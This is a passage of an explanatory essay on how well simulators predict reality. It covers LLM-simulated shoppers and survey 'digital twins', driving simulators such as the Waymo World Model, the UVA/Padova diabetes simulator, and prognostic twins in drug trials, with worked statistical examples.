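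Human judges also have trouble detecting this problem. Zhao and colleagues showed people pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was simulated. For Customer-R1, the judges answered "unsure" 47 per cent of the time, more often than for any of the other three simulators in that test, including OPTD.

A simulator that doubles every effect still ranks policies correctly, but it can lead a company to adopt a policy that isn't worth its cost. If a new policy must raise clicks by at least 1 per cent to cover the cost of the change, the company would wrongly approve one that raises them by 0.6 per cent, because the simulator would predict a rise of 1.2 per cent.

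### What one pair of policies can establish

UserArena's production test compares only one pair of policies. It is good evidence against the simulators that predicted almost no effect, but much weaker evidence for the simulator whose prediction came closest. Every simulator in the table got the direction of the effect right, but a random guess would have done so half the time.

Chance could also explain some of the differences between simulators. Suppose each simulated shopper sees 50 products and clicks on 5 per cent of them. With 5,000 shoppers per policy, the difference in click rates has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. If the real effect was 0.2 points, the effect ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, and the gap between 0.713 and 0.297 could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues publish the ratios but not the click rates behind them, so outsiders can't do this calculation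 with the actual rates.

A single pair also can't show whether a simulator is off by the same factor from test to test. Dividing GPT-6-Sol's prediction by 1.576 would make it match this test's result exactly, but any simulator that predicts some effect could be corrected this way for a single test.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested a general-purpose language model on 67 past comparisons of marketing designs on a large shopping site. For each comparison, they gave the model the profiles of 1,000 customers from the real test and asked whether each customer would click on the old version and on the new one. The model exaggerated the effects, typically by a wide margin, but got their direction right 70 per cent of the time.

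Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 per cent isn't clear evidence that the model's predictions contained any information about individual tests. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57 per cent of the time, and the model leaned towards positive predictions. The real effects were also so small that two runs of the same live test would agree on the direction only 69 per cent of the time, and a forecaster can't score much better than that when the recorded answers are so uncertain.

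They then tried to correct the exaggeration. They simulated the period before each test, for which they already knew what customers had done, and fitted a curve that turned simulated clicks into realistic ones. On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because when real effects are tiny, shrinking every prediction towards zero reduces the error even if the predictions contain no information. A better check would be whether the corrected predictions identify the best designs.

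*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), from the shop-software company Shopify, reports more encouraging results for design changes to 20 online shops. The researchers sent 600 simulated shoppers, with profiles based on each shop's real visitors, to browse the old and new versions of that shop. The simulation took less than an hour. For 69 per cent of the shops, it correctly predicted whether people would add products to their carts more or less often, and its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the real changes. When the profiles came from visitors to similar shops instead, the correlation fell to 0.27.

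With only 20 shops, guessing would get at least 14 directions right about 6 per cent of the time. The real changes came from comparing each shop before and after its redesign, not from a randomised test. Castelo and colleagues excluded shops with promotions, price changes or seasonal effects, but they may have missed other causes. They also chose shops where behaviour had measurably changed, which makes the direction easier to predict than in Hut and Masoero's tests.

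The size and direction of the error vary between studies. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used archived tests from the website Upworthy and found that a language model's raw answers produced an effect only 39 per cent as large as the human one. A correction fitted to human responses removed the difference.

They also prove that such a correction works for a new test under two conditions. First, once you know a person's traits and simulated response, the version they saw must not help predict their real response. This fails if, for example, the new page loads slowly and real visitors leave, but the model doesn't account for the delay. Second, the relationship between simulated and real responses must be the same in the new test as in the data used to fit the correction. A company can check both conditions on old tests, but checking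 them for a new idea requires showing it to people. The conditions are therefore hardest to justify for novel ideas, where a simulator would be most valuable.

### Twins of survey respondents

Survey researchers have tried to simulate particular people in much more detail. In this field, a digital twin is a language model that uses one person's answers to many questions to predict their answers to new ones.

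Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the idea in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, taking almost two and a half hours on average. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to hiring algorithms, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The twins, based on GPT-4.1, also answered the new studies' questions. Across the studies, the researchers compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

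One measure of success was accuracy, which is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The other measure was the correlation, across people, between their answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins of people with high answers also give high answers.

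| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which wasn't statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it is still weak.

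One of the two measures can improve without the other. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This can mislead even when the average is right. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the twins' ratings have one of 1, about 16 per cent of people fall at least two points below the average, but only 2 per cent of twins do. A company that used twins to study its angriest customers would underestimate how many it has.

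Peng and colleagues found several systematic biases as well:

- The full twins' answers were closer to those of models given only demographic facts than to the answers of the people they represented.
- The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- They expressed more trust in other people than the real respondents did, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
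- They knew too much. On questions with a factual answer, they tended to be right when people were wrong.

Some apparent successes may come from memorization. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected, and the twins showed this effect in a famous experiment that was probably described in the model's training data. They didn't show it in a new experiment designed to test the same thing.

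Changing the model helped little. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232. Zhang and Ma (2026) tested a newer set of models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and also found that most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced 5 to 11 of 16 psychological effects that the human respondents had shown. In one experiment, where an irrelevant number is supposed to sway people's guesses about how many African countries there are, one model's twins gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95 per cent of the time.

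Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict, for other models too. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did with about 180 real answers. That helps when nobody has answered the question yet, but it raises the issue of how many human answers the twins can save.

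### When twins can replace some of the people

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, propose a criterion called statistical substitutability. Digital twins can substitute for some of a survey's human respondents if combining the twins' answers with a smaller human sample gives an estimate at least as precise as the full human sample would, and still valid for the human population. The criterion applies to one question at a time, so twins might meet it for one survey item but not another.

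The combined estimate resembles the one that Badithela and colleagues use for robots, with an extra weight $\lambda$ on the simulated answers:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-\lambda\hat Y_j\right)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i$$

The first sum covers the $n$ people who answered the question themselves, where $Y_j$ is person $j$'s answer and $\hat Y_j$ is their twin's. The second sum covers the twins of $N$ other people who weren't asked.

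Suppose the discount company asks 100 subscribers to rate a new plan from 0 to 10, and their average is 6.0. The twins of those 100 average 7.2, and the twins of 10,000 other subscribers average 7.0. The twins' ratings are too high, but this bias cancels when the two twin averages are compared. The twins of the 100 average 0.2 points higher than the others, which suggests that the company happened to ask people who were slightly more enthusiastic than average, so the estimate for all subscribers should be a little lower than 6.0.

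How much lower depends on how well the twins track individuals. Say the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the twins' ratings have one of 1, and the correlation between them, $\rho$, is 0.4. The best weight is then about 0.79, and the estimate is 6.0 − 0.79 × 0.2 = 5.84. The combination reduces the variance of the estimate by

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

which here is 0.16/1.01, or about 16 per cent. The company would get the same precision by asking 119 people and using no twins, so the 10,000 twins are worth 19 human answers.

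With lower correlations, they are worth much less:

| Correlation | Human answers that 10,000 twins are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 19 |
| 0.26 | 7 |
| 0.197 | 4 |
| 0.028 | 0.1 |

Adding more twins hardly helps, since even an unlimited number can't reduce the variance by more than a fraction $\rho^2$. These figures also assume that the company knows the correlation and the best weight in advance. In practice, it must estimate both from the same 100 people, which reduces the gain.

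The same calculation gives the number of twins needed to make up for a shortfall in respondents. If a survey needed 1,000 people and got 900, no number of twins could fill the gap unless $\rho^2$ were more than 0.1, a correlation above 0.32. At a correlation of 0.4, the survey would need 1,500 twins.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 classic psychology experiments, using the published twins from the same dataset of 2,000 Americans. Each experiment compares two groups who see different versions of a question, as in an A/B test. The human sample already measures the difference between the groups, so the twins have to predict who gives unusually high or low answers within each group.

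The median correlation within groups was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. Wang and colleagues removed a tenth of the human answers and tried to make up for them with twins, but failed in all 500 attempts for every experiment.

Two of the experiments show that the size of the twins' average effect is a poor guide to how well they predict individual respondents. One tested whether people choose differently when options are described as gains rather than losses. The human effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' was 0.94, a fairly close match, but the correlation within groups was 0.003, so those twins couldn't replace a single respondent. The other tested how much proportions sway people's judgements. There the twins had the highest correlation of all, but their average effect was in the wrong direction. They would have been useless on their own but slightly useful alongside a human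 sample, which would have corrected the average.

The twins might have done badly because a person's background has little to do with most of these experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where a person's party obviously matters. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. Even with a weight chosen from the full human data, no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9 per cent. When the weight came from a small human sample, as it would in a real survey, using the twins often made the estimate less precise.

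Making the twins can also take far more time than it saves. If each of the 10,000 twins in the example needed a questionnaire as long as the one behind the public dataset, the subscribers would spend about 24,000 hours answering it, and the company would be able to ask one question of 19 fewer people. Twins make more sense when the company already has detailed records and can reuse them for many questions.

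Twins could also make an A/B test more precise without replacing it, as predictions of each patient's outcome do in some drug trials. Random assignment would still keep the comparison fair, and the predictions would only remove some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.197 within each group, the two-week test of click rates would finish about half a day sooner.

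## Self-driving cars: rehearsing events too rare to wait for

An online shop can test a new ranking policy in a couple of weeks, but testing whether new driving software prevents deaths takes far longer. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. At 2 million miles a week, that would take almost three years. If the fleet has 20 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, it would need about 14 billion miles, or about 135 years at the same pace, for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safer.

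The developers would change the software many times before then. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) points out that each change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the tests are meant to find. Minor crashes are more common and give quicker feedback, but software that reduces them won't necessarily reduce deaths.

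### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses, because Waymo's driving software uses both.

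Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to test whether it could have safely gone ahead where it actually yielded. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also ask in words for a change, such as snow or nightfall, or for an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

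The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo describes this as its most realistic method, since it starts from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't record lidar, so the model has to infer those measurements. Waymo could test this step with data from its own cars by giving the model only the camera video and comparing the lidar data it generates with the lidar data the cars recorded.

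The announcement includes no such comparison. It supports its claims of realism with example videos, but gives no error rates and no figures on whether the driving software makes the same decisions in simulation as on the road. It says the software has driven billions of virtual miles, but not how many of them this model generated.

### Checking a scene that nobody has recorded

Developers can check the simulator on an ordinary street by starting it from a recorded moment, giving it the steering and braking that the real car used, and comparing the generated images with the recorded ones. They can't do this for an elephant on the road if no car has recorded one, even though they need the simulator most for such rare events.

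Even an ordinary recording is only a partial check because, like a replayed fusion shot, it covers only what actually happened. If the real car yielded at a junction, the recording doesn't show what the other driver would have done if the car hadn't yielded.

As an indirect check, developers could withhold every lidar recording of snow from training, have the model generate snow, and compare the result with the withheld recordings. Success would be evidence that the model can extrapolate to new weather, but weaker evidence that it can extrapolate to new objects such as elephants. Developers could also stage some dangerous scenes on a closed track with dummies and inflatable cars. Guidelines from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenes compared.

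### Four ways to be wrong about a falling sofa

A developer might simulate whether a driverless car would stop in time if a sofa fell off a truck ahead of it on a wet freeway. The simulator can be wrong about what the sensors detect, how the car moves, how other drivers react and how often sofas fall this way.

If the generated sofa is clearer than a real one would be in heavy rain, the developer will overestimate the car's ability to detect it. A person can't judge this reliably by eye, because two images that look alike to us can produce different responses in a neural network. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners find lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce. One participant described models that behave differently after engineers convert them to run on a vehicle's computer. A test that runs the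 unconverted model could therefore give the wrong result even with perfect images.

Even with realistic images of the sofa, a simulator must model the car's braking correctly to predict whether the car can stop after detecting it. Suppose the simulated car is travelling at 67 mph and slows by 7 metres per second every second. It stops in 64 metres. If the wet road allows the real car to slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 113 metres, and it is still going about 44 mph at the point where the simulated car stopped.

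Whether a driverless car can safely swerve into the next lane depends on how the driver already there reacts. If simulated drivers always brake to make room, a policy trained in the simulator can learn to force its way in, which is a form of model exploitation. Testing against recorded traffic has a different problem, because the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the driverless car does.

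Finally, to estimate the overall risk, the developer needs to know how often such events happen. Suppose the car crashes in 1 per cent of simulated encounters with fallen furniture. If it meets fallen furniture once every million miles, it will crash this way about once every 100 million miles. If the encounters are ten times rarer, so are the crashes. A developer can generate a thousand falling sofas with a video model but can't learn from them how many a fleet will meet. Getting this frequency wrong would distort the risk estimate and could lead developers to work on the wrong problem, though they could still learn how the car handles a sofa.

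Research on driving simulators rarely covers all of this. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the reality gap in driving tests or tried to reduce it. They sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes, 61 used measurements from at least two families, and three used all four.

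Even several kinds of measurement don't show whether an error matters. A more realistic image may leave the car's decisions unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash. The review recommends running matched tests in simulation and reality and reporting two kinds of disagreement separately: false confidence, where the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road.

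### Which failures happen on a real car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They scanned a test track in California to build a digital copy for a conventional simulator, then ran the open-source driving software Apollo both in the simulator and on a Lincoln sedan. In each test the car turned right while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused.

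They simulated 1,294 versions and counted each as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres. About 2 per cent were unsafe. The researchers chose the range of behaviours and sampled it evenly, without measuring how real pedestrians hesitate, so the 2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Apollo endangers pedestrians.

On the track, they used a dummy as the pedestrian and ran seven of the versions several times each:

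| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe (5 versions) | 15 | 1 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases because testing random versions on the track would have been slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

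The simulator was less useful for declaring a case safe. In the one unsafe run in the second row, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One unsafe run out of 15 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 32 per cent, even if the runs were independent. Some of the disagreement came from the track tests, because someone had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

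A later experiment produced both false confidence and false alarms in the same simulator. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small-scale car that drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, planned a path and followed it.

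They also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car moved around the room while its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the system received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real car |
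|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the difficult obstacles, the modular system never failed in the simulator, so a developer relying on those results would have chosen it. On the real car, only the end-to-end system never failed. In the new room, both systems scored perfectly in the simulator, but the end-to-end system failed every real run.

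The simulator also had errors in its physics, and its car turned left in a circle with a radius 45 per cent too small. But using the real car's motion changed the results much less than using real sensor data did. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight real runs, which confirmed the cause of its earlier failures.

These are small numbers from a toy-sized car, and a full-size car in traffic could have different problems. Mixed reality is still a promising way to test events that nobody has recorded. A developer could add a virtual elephant to the sensor data of a real car on an empty track, so that the road, the light and the brakes were real. The developer would still have to guess how the elephant would appear to the lidar and how it would react to the car.

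### Turning a measured gap into a guarantee

The simulation lemma assumes a known limit on the simulator's errors. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) estimate such a limit from real trials. They start a real robot and its simple mathematical model in the same position, give both the same command, and measure how far apart the two are a fraction of a second later. They repeat this $N$ times and keep the largest gap.

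That gap will be at least as large as a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all further gaps, with confidence

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

To see why, consider the gap size that only 1 per cent of comparisons exceed. The largest measured gap can be smaller than this only if all $N$ comparisons fell in the other 99 per cent. With 300 comparisons, the chance of that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. The researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of future comparisons will have gaps no larger than the largest one measured.

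The researchers then add random errors up to this size to every step of the simulation and look for a controller that stays safe despite them. By the same formula, if the controller stays safe in all of 300 randomly chosen simulated runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would stay safe in at least 99 per cent of all such runs. Controllers chosen this way worked without further tuning on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one.

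The guarantee holds only if the real comparisons are independent and come from one fixed distribution that covers the conditions of use. If the team makes every comparison on a dry road, the guarantee does not extend to icy roads. A new controller can also break the fixed-distribution assumption by taking the robot into situations that were rare in the comparisons.

Covering rare events takes many real comparisons, even when the distribution is right. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 1 per cent to one in a million would take about 3 million. The guarantee for the gap also applies only to single steps, so errors can add up over a journey.

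A single limit can also make a controller too cautious in situations where the model is accurate. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the limit vary with the robot's situation and command, and account for randomness in the outcome. In one test, a controller from their earlier method, which ignored this randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller hit none in 1,000 runs, and the method guarantees with 95.95 per cent probability that its average path is safe.

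However, all of these runs took place in a simulator. The guarantee covers the gap between a simple set of equations and that simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality. They leave it to future work to measure the gap with real data. A developer who applied this method to a learned driving simulator would still need evidence that its elephants, wet roads and drivers were realistic.

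### What happened on the freeway

In November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars handled some freeway situations badly. On 5 November, three drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco, as ABC News reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries into active construction zones and similar incidents in May. Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

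These events don't show whether Waymo had simulated such scenes beforehand. The cars may have met something the simulations left out, or failed in a situation they had handled correctly in simulation.

Developers can use a recorded failure like this to test the simulator as well as the car, by recreating the construction zone and running the old software in it. If the simulated car stops correctly where the real ones drove in, something in the simulation is probably wrong, and a good result for the new software there would mean little. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, the developers have more reason to test a correction in that scene. They would still need to vary the cones, signs and lighting, because the next construction zone won't look exactly the same.

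## Diabetes and drug trials: simulations that regulators accept

Insulin takes effect within hours, whereas it would take years to show that a driverless fleet prevents deaths. Diabetes is therefore a good place to test a simulated patient, and in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted one in place of laboratory animals. Regulators give simulations a much smaller role in drug trials, which can take years.

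### From a meal to a dose of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that helps move glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can lower glucose enough to make the person pass out or die. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The algorithm is a policy, and its developers need a safe way to test it.

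The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, takes the place of the person. It consists of equations with fitted parameters. A simulated meal passes through the stomach and gut, and its glucose enters the blood. Insulin from the pump seeps in from under the skin, then makes the liver release less glucose and the body's tissues absorb more. The central equation tracks the glucose in the blood, $G_p$, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

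$$\frac{dG_p}{dt}=P+R-B-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t$$

Here $P$ is the glucose from the liver and $R$ is the glucose from the meal. $B$ is what the brain and other organs use without insulin, and $E$ is what the kidneys remove. The last two terms describe glucose moving between the blood and other tissues, which hold an amount $G_t$. If in one minute the liver adds 2 milligrams per kilogram, the meal adds 5, the brain uses 1 and a net 2 move into the tissues, the blood gains 4 milligrams per kilogram. This raises its glucose concentration by roughly 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

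The controller relies on a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where it usually lags behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes, as Kovatchev explains in *Diabetes Technology* (2012). If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a ten-minute lag means the sensor shows 90 when the blood is already at 70. Sensors also lose sensitivity and produce random errors. The simulator therefore includes errors in both the sensor and the pump. Without them, a controller could score well by keeping glucose just above the danger level, which would be unsafe with a real sensor.

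The simulator has 300 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. Its developers drew each patient's parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin, from distributions meant to match the range found in real patients, rather than copying particular people. Simulating a day for one patient takes less than two seconds, so someone designing a controller can test it for a simulated day on all 300 in under ten minutes.

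An average glucose level would be a poor score for a controller, since dangerous lows could cancel out highs. Kovatchev describes a risk score that corrects for this:

$$r=10\,\left[1.509\left((\ln g)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2$$

where $g$ is blood glucose in mg/dL. The score is zero at 112.5 and rises in both directions, but much faster below than above:

| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Risk score |
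|---|---|
| 50 | 22 |
| 70 | 8 |
| 112.5 | 0 |
| 180 | 8 |
| 250 | 22 |

A simulator error of 20 mg/dL therefore matters more when glucose is low than when it is high. Predicting 70 when the real value is 50 underestimates the risk by almost two thirds, while predicting 230 when the real value is 250 underestimates it by only a fifth.

### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Three months later, researchers in Virginia, Montpellier and Padua began human trials of a controller they had designed entirely in simulation.

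The decision covered only one kind of device and let simulation replace only one step before human trials. Kovatchev, who helped develop the simulator, writes that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people. He recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and rule out bad designs, and calls it a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them.

The simulator also only had to be better than animal testing, a fairly weak alternative. Animals process glucose differently from people, and a laboratory can't easily assemble a group of dogs that vary as much as 100 diabetic children. The next step after simulation was a medically supervised trial, where staff could step in if the controller performed badly. Like the fusion controller on HL-3, an insulin controller gets new measurements often enough to correct some of its errors.

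### How the virtual patients compared with real ones

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical trials run on simulated patients, reports that the simulator's results agreed with measurements in people but doesn't give a figure for how closely. It also reports that six controllers entered clinical practice after the FDA's decision, two of them cleared in both the United States and Europe. This is good evidence that developers could use the simulator to find workable designs. It is weaker evidence about the designs they rejected, because nobody tried those on patients.

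Agreement with human data can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Balmus and colleagues describe a study that used the simulator to compare two fast-acting insulins. The simulated insulin levels matched those measured in experiments with 19 people, but the researchers had used the same experiments to set the model's parameters. The match therefore shows that the equations can reproduce the data, but not that they can predict anything new.

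Early versions of the simulator focused on single meals and kept each virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin constant all day. Real sensitivity varies, and some people need more insulin around dawn. If a controller expects a dose to lower glucose from 140 to 90 mg/dL, but the person is 50 per cent more sensitive at that hour, glucose falls to 65, which is too low. A controller could pass every test in the early simulator without facing this problem. The 2017 version added variation in sensitivity over the day, so developers could test controllers over longer periods. In *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the simulator's remaining limits, including rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of meals high in fat or protein.

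Newer work fits the model to one person, creating a "digital twin". In a replay simulation, researchers adjust the model until it reproduces a patient's recorded glucose, insulin and meals, then rerun the same days with different insulin settings. Balmus and colleagues report that Kovatchev and colleagues used this method in a randomised trial with 72 people. The system adjusted each person's settings every two weeks, and participants with access to their twin could try changes on it first. They spent more time in the target glucose range. The trial measured whether patients did better, which matters more than the twin's accuracy. It didn't measure that accuracy, because it tested the twin, the adjustments and the extra attention to dosing together.

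### Forecasting how a patient would do on placebo

A two-week cycle of corrections is impossible in most drug trials. An Alzheimer's trial may follow people for well over a year because the disease progresses slowly. Some participants decline quickly and others hardly at all, whether or not they get the drug, and this variation is the main reason trials need so many people.

A digital twin can account for some of the variation in participants' outcomes. Here the twin is a model, fitted to the records of earlier patients, that uses a participant's measurements from before treatment to forecast how that person would do on placebo. PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), a method from the company Unlearn.AI, uses the forecast as a covariate, a variable that the analysis adjusts for. Researchers still assign people at random to drug or placebo and measure everyone's real outcome.

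Write $\bar Y_T$ and $\bar Y_C$ for the average outcomes in the treatment and control groups, and $\bar M_T$ and $\bar M_C$ for the average forecasts. The estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_T-\bar Y_C)-\beta\,(\bar M_T-\bar M_C)$$

Suppose people on the drug lose 4.0 points on a memory test and those on placebo lose 6.0, so the drug seems to reduce the loss by 2.0 points. The twins forecast a loss of 5.8 points for the drug group and 6.2 for the placebo group, which suggests that the drug group was slightly healthier by chance. With $\beta=0.5$, the adjustment removes 0.2 points of the apparent benefit and leaves 1.8.

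The saving in participants comes from subtracting predictable variation. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcomes within each group, $\sigma_M$ that of the forecasts, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The variance left after the adjustment is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-\beta M)=\sigma^2-2\beta\rho\,\sigma\sigma_M+\beta^2\sigma_M^2$$

This variance is smallest when $\beta=\rho\sigma/\sigma_M$, where it equals $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. The number of participants needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so it falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, which also limited how much the survey twins could reduce the sample size. With a correlation of 0.35, the reduction is 12.25 per cent, so a trial that would have needed 1,000 people needs 878.

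### Why a bad forecast does little harm

The twin can be badly wrong without biasing the result, which still comes from comparing real people on the drug with real people on placebo. The twin makes its forecast before anyone knows which treatment the person will get, and the assignment is random, so the average forecasts in the two groups differ only by chance. If the twin is three points too pessimistic about everyone, the error cancels. If its forecasts are random numbers, $\beta$ comes out close to zero and the adjustment barely changes the estimate.

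The trial will be too small if the developers overestimate the correlation. If they plan for 0.35 and recruit 878 people, but the real correlation is 0.15, the chance of detecting a real effect falls from the planned 80 per cent to about 76. The analysts also have to finalize the forecasts before they see any outcomes. If they tried several twins and kept the one that gave the best-looking drug effect, they would bring back the optimizer's curse. The adjustment doesn't repair a trial in which many people on the drug drop out, since the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

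In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a favourable qualification opinion on PROCOVA for mid- and late-stage trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test. The opinion covers a way of analysing randomised trials, so it doesn't certify that any particular twin is accurate. Such certification isn't needed, because the estimate is valid even if the twin is inaccurate.

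Researchers from Unlearn.AI and the drugmaker AbbVie later reanalysed AWARE, a completed trial of an Alzheimer's antibody. The correlations between the twins' forecasts and the participants' changes on several tests after 96 weeks ranged from 0.30 to 0.39, which corresponds to needing about 9 to 15 per cent fewer participants. If the whole reduction came from the placebo group, that group could be 17 to 26 per cent smaller. A smaller placebo group matters to volunteers, many of whom join a trial hoping to get the drug.

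Statisticians already adjust for simple facts such as age and the participant's first test score, so comparing the twin with a trial that has no adjustment overstates its saving. Suppose these facts alone have a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, and adding the twin raises it to 0.35. The simple adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by 9 per cent, and adding the twin brings the total reduction to 12 per cent. The twin therefore removes fewer than 4 per cent of the participants needed after the simple adjustment. The formula works for any forecast, including one from a regression with three variables, so a drugmaker should check how much a neural network adds to the regression before paying for one.

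### Replacing the control group

A more ambitious proposal is to give everyone the drug and compare them with their own twins. The estimate becomes

$$\hat\tau=\bar Y_T-\bar M_T$$

and nothing cancels the twin's errors. Suppose the twins forecast an average loss of 6 points, but these people would really have lost 5 on placebo. A useless drug then appears to save one point. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 6 points and the trial has 400 people, the standard error is 0.3, so the useless drug would pass the usual test of statistical significance about nine times in ten. A larger trial would make matters worse, because it would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. In PROCOVA, the same one-point error would have had no effect on the estimate.

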